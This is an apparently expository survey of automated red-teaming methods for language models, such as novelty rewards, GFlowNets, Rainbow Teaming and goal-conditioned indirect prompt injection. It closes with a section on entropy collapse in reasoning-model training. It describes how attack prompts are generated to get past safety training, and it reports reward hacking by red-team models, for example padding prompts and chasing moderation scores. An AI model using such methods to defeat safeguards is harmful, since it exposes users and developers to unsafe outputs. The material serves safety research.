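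The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the novelty reward, because Yun and colleagues used only its embedding term and left out Self-BLEU. Training was unstable as well. Before any safety training, Gemma withstood an average of 33.3% of the novelty-trained model's prompts over three runs, with a standard deviation of 47.1 points. These figures would result if nearly every prompt worked in two runs and none worked in the third.

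### Changing the target during training

In earlier methods the target stays the same throughout training, so a prompt that works once keeps working. Yun and colleagues interrupt training every 1,000 steps, collect the prompts that have succeeded, and train the target to refuse them. The target generates the refusals for this training when instructed to refuse. The red-team model then restarts from its original weights with an empty memory, while a separate collection keeps the successful prompts from every round.

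This changes which prompts earn a high reward. The training objective includes a KL penalty with a weight β of only 0.1, so a modest gap in toxicity has a large effect on the ideal probabilities. Suppose two kinds of prompt are equally natural, but one draws replies with a toxicity of 0.9 and the other 0.5. An ideally trained red-team model would produce the first kind e^(0.4/0.1), or about 55, times as often as the second. If refusal training lowers the first kind's toxicity to 0.05, the ideal model would instead produce the second kind about 90 times as often, so the red-team model no longer gains anything by returning to its old subject.

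Unlike a novelty reward, refusal training doesn't require developers to choose a measure of similarity. It lowers the reward for any prompt the target has learned to refuse, including paraphrases whose embeddings are far from the original. Similarity is then judged by how the target responds, which is close to what developers want to know. This works only if the refusals generalise to the right extent. If the target learns to refuse only the exact wording, paraphrases still earn a reward, and if it learns to refuse an entire subject, other weaknesses within that subject become harder to find.

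The strongest evidence for the method comes from a test that doesn't depend on category labels. For each red-team model, Yun and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the target to refuse 1,024 of that model's prompts, then tested the copy on prompts from the other methods. The table gives the average share of prompts blocked across the four targets.

| Target learned to refuse prompts from | Blocks novelty-reward prompts | Blocks GFlowNet prompts | Blocks changing-target prompts |
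|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with novelty reward | 100% | 61% | 51% |
| GFlowNet | 84% | 98% | 72% |
| GFlowNet with changing target | 99% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

A target trained on the novelty-trained model's prompts let through about half of the changing-target prompts. It should have blocked most of them if they were rewordings of what the novelty-trained model had already found. A target trained on the changing-target prompts let through less than 1% of the novelty-trained model's prompts, which suggests that the changing-target prompts cover nearly everything that model found and a good deal more. Both results still depend on Llama Guard 2's classification of what counted as blocked.

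The paper's headline claim, an improvement of more than 400 times over the GFlowNet, is much less informative. That figure is the new method's success rate against a target trained on GFlowNet prompts (31.28%) divided by the GFlowNet's success rate against a target trained on the new method's prompts (0.07%). It is large almost entirely because the second rate is so small. For Gemma, the same calculation gives about 40.

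The changing target added only 6% to training time. It also strengthened both PPO with a novelty reward and a simpler algorithm with no reward for diversity, so a fixed target seems to contribute to the narrowing whichever algorithm is used. Safety training barely changed the smallest target's scores on six general benchmarks, but none of them measures how often the model refuses harmless questions. The evaluation should include that test because the method collects questions about tetanus as attacks.

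### How the novelty reward weakens

*DiveR-CT* offers a mathematical explanation for why embedding novelty stops working. The embedding term is an average over the whole archive, so after t prompts, copying the latest one exactly lowers the reward by at most 2/(t + 1), or about 0.0002 after 10,000 prompts. A penalty this small does almost nothing to discourage the red-team model from repeating itself.

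The red-team model can also collect nearly the full novelty reward for each near-copy of an unusual prompt. Suppose a prompt has an average similarity of only 0.1 to the 10,000 prompts before it, and therefore earns a high reward. With 100 copies of it in the archive, its average similarity is still only 0.109. Plots of the embeddings in *DiveR-CT* fit this account, as the prompts generated with the original novelty reward moved mainly in one direction.

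The remedy is to compare each new prompt with only its 16 nearest neighbours in the archive. Once the archive holds 16 copies of a prompt, another copy gets the minimum novelty reward because all its neighbours are copies. The Self-BLEU term doesn't need this remedy, because a single earlier copy produces full overlap. The baseline in *Active Attacks* used only the embedding term, so its collapse may be partly due to a flaw that the complete novelty reward would have reduced.

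*DiveR-CT* argues that the toxicity reward also limits diversity. The original method gives a higher reward for a reply with a toxicity score of 0.96 than for one with 0.83, although both count as failures, and this pulls the red-team model towards the few prompts with the highest scores. *DiveR-CT* sets a threshold for the average toxicity instead. The weight on toxicity rises automatically when the average is too low and falls when it is high enough, which gives the diversity rewards more influence on training. The penalty for gibberish works in the same way.

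In the main experiments, both models were small versions of GPT-2. At a success rate of about 87%, *DiveR-CT* scored 0.75 on one minus Self-BLEU, compared with 0.57 for the original novelty reward. The average embedding distance rose only slightly, from 0.360 to 0.378. The embedding version of the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different items a set contains, rose from 0.076 to 0.110. The Vendi score is useful here because a few distant clusters can produce a high average distance.

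The separate test of the nearest-neighbour rule is less convincing than the mathematics. Going back to comparing against the whole archive raised the average embedding distance from 0.391 to 0.411 and lowered the Vendi score from 0.123 to 0.117, both within the reported margins of error. Adding the rule to the original novelty method had a clearer effect, raising the Vendi score from 0.083 to 0.102. The explanation is probably right about how the reward fades, but the fading seems to account for only part of the lost variety.

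None of these scores identifies a new kind of failure. The closest evidence comes from a run with Llama Guard 2 as the classifier, in which *DiveR-CT* found prompts about cybersecurity that neither the original novelty reward nor ordinary reinforcement learning had found. In *Active Attacks*, by contrast, the novelty-trained model's published examples were all about weaknesses in computer networks. The two studies used different red-team models and targets, and such differences may affect which topics a narrow search finds. A category that one method finds and another misses is therefore weak evidence unless it recurs across several runs.

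Classifier errors also remain a problem, and changing how the archive works cannot correct them. In one published success against Llama 2, the model replied with a mock complaint about a horde of zombies, which the classifier rated 99% likely to be toxic.

### Separating the goal from the attack

In December 2024, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI divided red-teaming into two steps in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, because a red-team model that can choose its own subject tends to choose an easy one. A language model first produces a long list of varied goals, either from a few examples or by rewriting an existing dataset. The red-team model then receives one goal at a time and learns to write prompts that achieve it. Another language model judges whether the target's reply met the goal by answering a yes-or-no question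 specific to that goal.

Varied goals didn't guarantee varied prompts, because the red-team model often reused one pattern for many goals. Beutel and colleagues therefore let it make several attempts at each goal and rewarded each later attempt for differing from the most similar earlier one. Since the goals were already varied, they removed from each prompt's embedding the directions in which the goals' embeddings differed. They then measured distance in what remained, which they treated as the prompt's style.

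The red-team model easily exploited the diversity reward by padding its prompts with arbitrary text. A length penalty reduced the incentive to pad.

The full reward multiplies its parts, whereas Hong and colleagues added theirs. The difference matters when a prompt is novel but ineffective. Suppose one prompt scores 1.0 for novelty and 0.1 for success, and another scores 0.5 for both. Adding the scores gives the first prompt the higher reward (1.1 against 1.0), while multiplying them gives it the lower one (0.1 against 0.25).

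The target was GPT-4 Turbo and the red-team model was about the size of GPT-3.5, so this experiment used much larger models than most research on diversity rewards. In the main test, an attempt succeeded if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply. The last column gives the share of attempts whose reply met the assigned goal.

| Method | Embedding distance | Style distance | Flagged replies | Assigned goal met |
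|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% | 0% |
| Novelty reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% | 1% |
| Assigned goals, trained on single attempts | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% | 15% |
| Assigned goals, trained on several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% | 3% |
| The same, with the reward for style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% | 3% |

The approach clearly beat the novelty reward when judged by distance. Beutel and colleagues also read the prompts and found those from the novelty-trained model "fairly uniform to the human eye" despite their seemingly high diversity scores. The novelty reward was also unreliable, with a standard deviation of 42 points in its success rate over three runs.

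In the final column, however, the versions with the greatest distances met their goals in only 3% of attempts, which undermines the idea that varied goals lead to varied failures. Beutel and colleagues explain that the red-team model often optimized for the moderation score and largely ignored the goal. This was possible because the success term in their reward averaged the goal score and the moderation score, so a prompt that drew a flagged reply on the wrong subject could still receive half of that term. The two baselines' low figures are unsurprising because their reward never included the goals.

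A second experiment removed this loophole. It tested indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in outside material, such as a web page, make a model do something its user never requested. No general classifier can recognise every such failure, so the yes-or-no question was the only measure of success. The red-team models trained on several attempts achieved their assigned goals 35% to 42% of the time. Dividing the work can therefore produce different kinds of failure, as long as the red-team model earns no reward for a failure it wasn't asked to find.

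### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) is trained to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. If three prompts had rewards of 6, 3 and 1, a perfect GFlowNet would produce them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Variety is therefore part of the objective and needs no separate bonus.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, applied the method to test prompts. For each prompt x, training reduces the error

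(log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²

where π(x) is the prompt's probability under the red-team model, R(x) is its reward and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. The error is zero for every prompt when π(x) = R(x)/Z. No one can add up the rewards of all possible prompts, so the model learns an estimate of Z as it trains. The reward combines toxicity with the prompt's probability under the original language model, which keeps the text natural.

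Lee and colleagues note that, for text, GFlowNet training is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning that also maximises entropy. A practical advantage is that a GFlowNet can learn from stored prompts written earlier in training, while PPO learns from what the current model writes and can forget old successes. After the main training, Lee and colleagues also train a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the best stored prompts, all weighted equally.

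The resulting prompts had a 63% success rate against Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model and an average embedding distance of 0.68. PPO with a novelty reward produced more varied prompts, with an average distance of 0.85, but none succeeded. This adds to the doubt about the 196 successes that Hong and colleagues reported against the same model, although Lee and colleagues used a different classifier, Llama Guard, and a different training set-up.

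Many of the prompts also worked on models not used in training. Lee and colleagues trained against a small Gemma model, then tested the prompts on ten other models, where between 23% and 77% succeeded. The novelty-trained model had produced no prompts that worked on Gemma, so it had none to transfer to other models.

The GFlowNet examples in *Active Attacks* all fell into the privacy category, even though that version included the imitation stage. A GFlowNet learns only from prompts it has tried or stored. If it never comes across a successful prompt about another subject, the correct proportions for that subject have no effect on training.

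### Gibberish and the fluency filter

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, identify two more reasons why such a model can collapse. One is that Z is hard to estimate accurately when the number of possible prompts is enormous. They avoid estimating it by comparing prompts in pairs. If one prompt has a reward of 0.8 and another 0.2, the first should be four times as probable, whatever Z is. The other reason is that rewards are noisy, because the same prompt can draw different replies and scores. They therefore ignore pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, since the difference may be noise.

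The other reason is that a red-team model may end up producing gibberish. Kwon and colleagues report that toxicity classifiers assign scores of about 0.2 to 0.3 to meaningless text, more or less at random. When real successes are rare, the model may find nothing that scores higher.

Sampling in proportion to reward makes this more serious, because the number of gibberish strings matters as well as their scores. Suppose there were 1,000 good prompts with a reward of 1 each and a million gibberish strings with a reward of 0.2 each. The gibberish would have a total reward of 200,000, against 1,000 for the good prompts, so even a perfectly trained GFlowNet would write a good prompt only about 0.5% of the time.

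The usual protection against nonsense is to multiply the reward by the prompt's probability under the original model, as Lee and colleagues do. But that probability also falls when a prompt is longer or its subject is less common, so giving it a large weight suppresses good prompts as well as nonsense. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, three grammatical prompts had almost the same toxicity, but the natural logarithm of their probability was −26 for the shortest and −83 and −88 for the others.

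Kwon and colleagues replace it with a filter that uses only the least probable tokens in each prompt. The filter averages those tokens' log-probabilities under the original model and sets the reward to zero if the average falls below a threshold. A short burst of nonsense can then disqualify a prompt that otherwise reads well, and a long sentence no longer loses reward just for its length. Above the threshold, fluency has no further effect on the reward, so the red-team model gets no extra reward for using the most ordinary phrasing.

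With all three changes, Kwon and colleagues report a success rate of 92% and 134 unique attacks, compared with 17 for the earlier GFlowNet. The fluency filter can keep gibberish out of that count, but two fluent prompts can still exploit the same weakness.

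## Rainbow Teaming: a grid that fixes what counts as different

With a novelty reward, a similarity score determines what counts as different. In *Rainbow Teaming* (February 2024), Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues instead chose the categories of difference in advance, arranged them as a grid, and searched for the most effective prompt for each cell. If a hundred rewordings of a prompt belong in the same cell, at most one is kept.

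### MAP-Elites and its grid of winners

The idea comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program makes random changes to its best solutions and keeps the changes that help. Such programs often settle early on one or a few solutions. An older remedy, novelty search, selects solutions only for behaving differently from one another. Mouret and Clune (2015) point out in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* that novelty search works poorly when the range of possible behaviours is very large. Quality-diversity search instead looks for a varied set of solutions, each good for its kind. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume* compares these kinds to ecological niches, because individuals compete directly only with others in the same niche.

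Mouret and Clune's algorithm, MAP-Elites, uses two functions. The fitness function f(x) measures how well a solution x performs. The feature function b(x) returns the solution's descriptor, a short list of properties the user wants to vary. For robot designs, fitness could be speed and the descriptor could be height and weight. Dividing each property into ranges produces a grid, and the algorithm searches for the fastest robot in each cell.

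The algorithm starts with random designs, then repeatedly picks an occupied cell, makes an altered copy of the design there, and measures the copy's speed, height and weight. The copy goes into the cell that matches its height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot. A slow robot can therefore survive if it is the fastest of its size, and a later change may turn it into a fast robot of another size. Mouret and Clune call the stored solutions diverse by definition, "at least according to the dimensions of the feature space", but two robots of different heights might still walk the same way.

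### One iteration of Rainbow Teaming

The main grid in *Rainbow Teaming* has ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, and ten attack styles, which are ways of phrasing a request. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. An iteration has six steps:

1. The program draws a stored prompt at random.
2. It chooses a different cell as the destination, favouring cells whose current prompt works badly.
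3. A language model called the mutator rewrites the prompt twice, once for the destination's risk category and once for its attack style.
4. The program discards the result if its word overlap with the original prompt, measured by a score called BLEU, is too high.
5. The target model replies to the new prompt, and a judge model compares this reply with the reply to the prompt already in the cell.
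6. The prompt that drew the more unsafe reply keeps the cell.

The mutator and the judge were both Llama 2 models with 70 billion parameters. The judge voted several times with the replies in different orders to reduce order bias.

Step 2 strongly favours weak cells. *FERRET* (Pala, Toh and colleagues, 2025), a later extension of the method, makes the probability of choosing a cell proportional to e^((1 − fitness)/T), where fitness is a safety classifier's estimate of how likely the reply is to be unsafe. With T at 0.1, the value in *Rainbow Teaming*, the search chooses a cell with a fitness of 0.2 about 1,100 times as often as one with 0.9. It therefore spends little time on cells that already hold a good prompt.

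MAP-Elites measures a new robot before choosing its cell, whereas Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell first and assumes that the mutator followed its instructions. Samvelyan and colleagues did this because a classifier could sort prompts wrongly and the mutator might produce no prompts in whole categories if it weren't given a target. The drawback is that a prompt may not match its cell's label, since the label describes only what the mutator was told to write.

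### Why gibberish is less likely

Rainbow Teaming does not train the mutator with reward, so a nonsensical prompt that scores highly stays in one cell but doesn't change the mutator. The mutator is an ordinary language model and will usually write readable text even when the prompt it is rewriting is odd.

Selection can still favour bad prompts. The judge in the safety experiments evaluates only the replies, so a nonsensical prompt that drew an unsafe reply would win its cell. Oddities could also build up over many rounds of rewriting.

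Samvelyan and colleagues saw a form of reward hacking when they replaced the judge with the score from Llama Guard. The resulting prompts did better by Llama Guard's measure but worse by GPT-4's, and the researchers found them lower in quality. The search also nearly stopped once the scores reached their maximum of 1. A judge that compares two replies avoids this limit because it can always prefer a more harmful one.

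### A small grid of trivia questions

Samvelyan and colleagues also used the method to find trivia questions that a model answers wrongly. The grid had three axes: ten topics, four question words and ten length ranges. They targeted the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and compared its answers with those of the 70-billion-parameter version. A question scored 1 if the judge considered it factual and preferred the larger model's answer. Any other question scored 0.1 and could enter only an empty cell, as a starting point for later rewrites. In one successful case, the smaller model said the ship in *Moby-Dick* was the USS Enterprise, while the larger one correctly answered Pequod.

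The table shows an invented grid with three topics and two question words, before and after three rewrites of the *Moby-Dick* question. Scores are in brackets.

| Cell | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arts, "what" | What was the ship in *Moby-Dick* called? (1) | No change |
| Arts, "who" | Who painted the Mona Lisa? (0.1) | No change |
| Travel, "what" | Empty | What ship took Ishmael out of Nantucket? (1) |
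| Travel, "who" | Who first reached the South Pole? (1) | No change |
| Nature, "what" | What is the largest ocean? (0.1) | What ship hunted the great white whale? (1) |
| Nature, "who" | Empty | Who is the most impressive whale hunter? (0.1) |

Coverage, the share of cells that contain a question, rises from 67% to 100%. The average score of the filled cells rises from 0.55 to 0.70, and the number of successful questions from two to four. But three of the four ask for the name of the same ship, so the grid still reveals only two gaps in the model's knowledge. The rewrites share little wording with the original, so they would pass the overlap filter. The question about whale hunters asks for an opinion, but it counts towards coverage because its cell was empty.

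In the real experiment, the full method reached 97% coverage and an average score of 0.91. A version that wrote every question from scratch reached 90% and 0.79. Since a question can score only 1 or 0.1, these averages imply that about 90% of the cells held a successful question in the full method and about 77% in the other version. Rewriting old questions clearly helped to fill the grid, especially the cells for short questions.

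The judge had instructions to reject vague or nonsensical questions, but it didn't always follow them. One of the three successful questions in the paper asks where a famous equation about gravity was first proposed, but doesn't specify which equation.

### Success rates and near-copies

After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 classified the replies to about 92% of the stored prompts as unsafe for both the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The figure was 98% for the less cautious Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, and at least 90% for the largest Llama 2 model. Prompts found against one model worked on others about half as often on average, though those found against Mistral worked on Llama 2 only 1% of the time.

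Four of the researchers checked 100 replies and considered 70% unsafe, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard. The sample included runs in which Llama 2 had extra safety instructions, which explains the lower rates. The researchers agreed with each other 83% of the time and with the classifiers almost as often. These checks are much better evidence that the replies were harmful than the unchecked labels in the research on novelty rewards.

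The choice of classifier mattered far more in a test with 100 specified harmful requests. Samvelyan and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts and counted a prompt as successful if any of four replies was classified as harmful. With Llama Guard, 66 prompts were successful, covering 41 of the requests. With the benchmark's own classifier, eight were successful, covering seven. A high success rate in the open-ended search therefore doesn't mean the method can obtain a particular harmful answer on demand.

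The clearest evidence about labels comes from an experiment without the overlap filter, which normally discards about 24% of the rewritten prompts:

| | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Successful prompts, according to GPT-4 | 92% | 99% |
| Self-BLEU (higher means more repetition) | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Compression ratio of the whole set | 3.1 | 6.4 |

The compression ratio is how many times smaller a file-compression program can make the text, so repetition raises it. Without the filter, the search reused highly effective prompts in several cells. Both grids had prompts filed under 100 different labels, but the grid built without the filter was far more repetitive.

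The filter reduces copying but does not eliminate it. It compares each prompt only with the one it came from, so two rewrites of the same prompt can be nearly identical to each other.

### Training the target on the prompts

A set of prompts that covers many weaknesses should also help repair them. Samvelyan and colleagues filled 15 grids with a total of 1,500 prompts designed to attack the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 grids and tested it on those from the other three. The success rate of the test prompts, as scored by GPT-4, fell from 92% to 0.3%. The model's scores on two general benchmarks, one for mathematics and one for knowledge, fell by less than one percentage point.

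The 0.3% figure overstates how complete the repair was. The test prompts came from the same mutator, categories and original target as the training prompts, so the two sets probably had many attacks in common. When the researchers ran a new search against the repaired model, 39% of the prompts in the final grid succeeded. That is a large improvement on 92%, but the 1,200 training prompts had still left weaknesses in the same 100 categories.

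Samvelyan (2024) reports in his doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, that Rainbow Teaming helped to evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

### Checking the labels

Pala and colleagues tested how well the labels matched the replies. They ran Rainbow Teaming with a much smaller mutator, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and measured success in two ways. Llama Guard 2 counted a reply only if it violated the risk category of the prompt's cell, while GPT-4 counted any unsafe reply. Against Llama 2, the success rate was 49% by the first measure and 92% by the second. In the cells labelled as violent crime, the rates were 0% and 90%.

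Many prompts therefore seem to have worked despite being in the wrong row of the grid. Differences between the classifiers may explain some of the gap, and the small mutator probably made the problem worse. With the original 70-billion-parameter mutator, the success rate was 95% even when the Llama Guard check required the right category.

Pala and colleagues then added a filter that discards a prompt if Llama Guard 2 assigns it to a different risk category from its label. The stricter success rate rose from 49% to 89%, but the share of replies GPT-4 judged unsafe fell from 92% to 81%. A grid is harder to fill when the prompts have to match their labels. The filter checks only the risk category, so a prompt can still have the wrong attack style.

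*FERRET* also writes several candidates per iteration and uses a scoring function to choose among them. When Llama Guard 2 supplied the score, it rated every prompt in the final grid a success, but GPT-4 rated only 78% as successes. With a reward model trained on 24,000 comparisons between prompts, the success rate was 95% under both Llama Guard 2 and GPT-4. The reward model only ranked the candidates and did not train the mutator. The paper's headline improvement of 46 percentage points is the rise from the original 49% to this 95%, and the category filter alone accounts for 40 of those points. Better scoring also cut the time to reach a 75% success rate from 202 minutes to 112, but the time to reach 90% fell by only 15%.

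### Memory and larger archives

Another extension, *Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, June 2024), stores the last three successful prompts for each cell, with a language model's comments on how well they worked, and gives this history to the mutator when it writes the next prompt. Against Llama 2, the success rate was 74%, compared with 54% for the researchers' own version of Rainbow Teaming. They could not reproduce the original Rainbow Teaming results, which they attribute mainly to their smaller mutator. Storing more prompts didn't always help. After 1,000 iterations, the success rate was 65% with three stored prompts and 49% with four.

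Toh and colleagues also report that diversity improved from 0.89 to 0.95 on Shannon's evenness index. The index is −Σ p log p divided by the logarithm of the number of categories, where p is each risk category's share of the successes. It measures only how evenly the successes are spread across categories. A grid with one success in each category scores a perfect 1, and so does a grid with ten in each, even if all ten are paraphrases of one another.

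Ruby Teaming had 81 successes and the baseline had 59. Of the 22 additional successes, 13 came from the privacy and specialised advice categories. The gain in specialised advice is doubtful because Llama Guard 2 can count ordinary medical information as a hazard.

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, April 2025) removed the limit of one prompt per cell. The method generates 20 candidates per iteration and stores every one that passes the diversity filter and that a small safety classifier estimates is more than 60% likely to have drawn an unsafe reply. Against Ministral, an 8-billion-parameter model from Mistral, it collected an average of 10,418 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. When Dang and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell, the success rate on one set of starting prompts was 96%, compared with 54% for Rainbow Teaming.

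The much larger archive is not evidence of more variety. Dang and colleagues calculated diversity for the version with one prompt per cell, because comparing all the prompts would have taken too much computation. That version scored 0.84 on one minus Self-BLEU, the same as Rainbow Teaming. In the full archive, the roughly 100 prompts in each cell could be close variations on one attack, since the rule for adding a prompt doesn't compare it with those already there. *RainbowPlus* also loses some of the grid's protection against repetition, because prompts no longer compete for a single place in each cell.

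Its success rate varied widely between targets. In a separate test with 400 harmful requests, it averaged 81% across 12 models, slightly above the best competing method. Ten of the 12 were open models with about 7 billion parameters. On OpenAI's small commercial models, it reached 29% for GPT-4o mini and 6% for GPT-4.1 nano, where the competing method reached 20.5%.

### Who chooses the axes

A grid can reveal only the kinds of failure its designers thought to include. The ten risk categories in the original safety experiments had no row for privacy, so even a full grid with perfect labels could leave that subject untested. Toh and colleagues used a different list that included privacy, and their baseline succeeded in only 30% of those cells. Categories can also overlap. If a grid has one row for planning crimes and another for fraud, a request for help with a scam fits both.

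Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that fixed categories are a limitation and suggest that future methods could discover categories automatically. Later research has moved partly in this direction. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) lists Rainbow Teaming's inability to add new attacks as a gap. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) has the mutator write as different personas, including expert testers and ordinary users, and generates new ones during the search. This adds possibilities nobody listed at the start, but a new persona may only change the tone of an old attack.

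Fixed axes remain in use, partly because they make the results easy to read. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) applies MAP-Elites with two named dimensions, strategy type and encoding method. It reports different patterns of weakness in GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A developer can use such a map to decide what to repair first, which is difficult with a single embedding distance.

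People have mostly checked whether the attacks worked. In a cybersecurity experiment in *Rainbow Teaming*, for instance, an automatic evaluation classed every prompt as a success, while human experts judged 80% to 94% of them successful. To check whether the grid's axes capture real differences, people would have to group the successful prompts by why they worked, without seeing the labels. If prompts from many cells ended up in one group, the attacks would be less varied than the grid suggests.

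## Entropy collapse and what a uniform entropy bonus does

A grid like the one in *Rainbow Teaming* requires someone to list the kinds of difference in advance. Developers can do without such a list when they train reasoning models, which write out their working before the final answer, because a correct answer earns a verifiable reward whichever method the model used. But policy entropy, the randomness in the model's choice of the next token, usually falls almost to zero early in this training. This fall is called entropy collapse, and it leaves the model writing nearly the same solution every time.

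One remedy for entropy collapse is to reward entropy at every token, but a slightly too large reward turns the text into noise. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) calls this failure "entropy explosion" and argues that training has to keep entropy in a stable range between collapse and explosion.

### How quickly entropy runs out

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. The first 200 of 2,400 training steps produced 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%, so the last two-thirds of training improved accuracy very little.

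Accuracy and entropy followed a simple curve:

R = −a·e^H + b

Here R is accuracy on validation questions, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. The quantity e^H is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between. It is 1 when the model is certain and 2 when it is evenly split between two tokens. According to the formula, accuracy rises steadily as e^H shrinks, reaching a maximum of b − a when e^H is 1. When Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of their runs with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, it predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

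Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, gives one reason why learning stalls when entropy runs out. In an idealised setting, Shen proves that the size of the gradient, which determines how far a training step moves the policy, is at most twice the policy's entropy. In GRPO, a model with no entropy gives the same answer every time it attempts a given question, so every advantage is zero.

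### The covariance between probability and advantage

Cui and colleagues also derived a formula for the change in entropy from one training step to the next:

H_new − H_old ≈ −η · Cov(log π(a), π(a)·A(a))

Here η is the learning rate, π(a) is the probability of a possible next token a, and A(a) is its advantage. The covariance is positive when the two quantities tend to be high together, so entropy falls when tokens that are already likely have high advantages, and rises when rare tokens have higher ones.

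The example is easier with a related algorithm, the natural policy gradient, because the second quantity is then just A(a). Suppose a model starts a geometry solution with algebra 80% of the time and with a drawing 20% of the time. If only algebra leads to the right answer, the expected reward is 0.8, and the advantages are 0.2 for algebra and −0.8 for the drawing. The covariance is 0.22, so entropy falls. If only the drawing works, the covariance is −0.22 and entropy rises, because training moves probability to the rarer choice.

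The formula doesn't explain the collapse by itself. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) derives a similar identity from the definition of entropy, and that identity holds whatever causes the probabilities to change. Entropy collapses because the answers the models consider probable tend to be the correct ones. In a run with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training. It was larger on easy questions, where the model's confidence was better justified.

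The paper's abstract says that the measured covariance and the change in entropy "matched exactly", but the body claims only that the two curves behave similarly. That similarity is still good evidence that the relationship holds approximately.

A few tokens account for much of the effect. In the first training step, the average covariance was 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 in the top 0.02%. A weakness of this estimate is that it compares each token with the average of a whole batch, which mixes many different points in the text, whereas the theory compares possible next tokens at the same point. This mismatch is probably the "unreasonable state-equivalence assumption" that *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) says distorts the result.

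### Positive advantages as the main cause

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (November 2025), Jin, Gao and colleagues tested which tokens cause entropy collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, once without the tokens with negative advantages and once without those with positive advantages. With verifiable rewards, a positive advantage normally means that the token belongs to a correct answer. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks and, in the last column, over two benchmarks for programming and following instructions.

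| Tokens used in training | Entropy | Accuracy, mathematics | Pass@64, mathematics | Pass@64, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 20.4% | 68.4% | 55.3% |
| All (ordinary GRPO) | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 52.5% |
| Only advantages of zero or more | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% | 52.5% |
| Only advantages of zero or less | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% | 44.3% |

Training on correct answers alone produced the lowest entropy. Training the model only to avoid wrong answers kept entropy high and still more than doubled its accuracy. This higher-entropy model had the best pass@64 in mathematics but by far the worst on the other tasks.

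Jin and colleagues give an incomplete argument that positive advantages make common tokens more common because the model draws them more often. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, and both have an advantage of 1. Each time the model draws the common token, training raises that token's score by 0.2. Each time it draws the rare one, training lowers the common token's score by 0.8. The model draws the common token four times as often, so the changes cancel on average.

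Chance upsets this balance. In eight draws, the rare token has a 17% chance of never appearing, and training then strengthens only the common one, which makes the rare token even less likely to appear next time. Negative advantages have the opposite effect because they weaken whichever token the model has just drawn. This fits the experiment and complements the covariance result, which describes the average effect when the tokens' advantages differ.

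The finding may also depend on how the answers were sampled. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) reports that correct and incorrect samples have opposite effects on entropy, and that these effects switch direction depending on the sampling temperature. Correct answers sampled at a high temperature can slow or reverse the collapse, presumably because they contain more rare tokens.

### Clipping, repeated updates and small datasets

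The upper clipping limit in PPO and GRPO, which restricts how far a token's probability can rise, also speeds up the collapse. With the usual limit of 20%, a token at 80% can rise to 96%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that this limit lowers entropy, while the limit on how far a probability can fall raises it.

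Jin and colleagues got similar results. When they raised the upper limit to 28%, entropy was 0.54 instead of 0.018. When they removed both limits, it was 0.067, so clipping contributes to the collapse but isn't the main cause. Making more updates from the same batch of answers also lowered entropy, from 0.118 with one update per batch to 0.018 with four.

Small datasets also make entropy collapse worse. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, found much lower entropy when they trained on 32 examples than on 1,000. They attribute this to the model overfitting to a few of its own solutions. Adding 1,000 everyday common-sense questions helped, even though the subject was unrelated.

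Low entropy doesn't always ruin accuracy, though. A model that Jin and colleagues trained on about 600 mathematics problems had lower entropy than one trained on 17,000 but performed about as well.

### Whether accuracy has to cost entropy

Cui and colleagues describe their curve as the model trading entropy for accuracy, but the fit alone can't establish that. Both quantities change quickly at the start of training and then level off, so they would follow a smooth curve even if neither caused the other.

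Jin and colleagues tested the idea by adjusting an entropy bonus throughout training to keep entropy near its starting level of about 0.37. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, still rose, ending at 34.0% compared with 31.4% for ordinary GRPO. Across all five mathematics benchmarks, however, the difference was only 0.4 points. The model could evidently learn without losing entropy, but preserving it brought little benefit.

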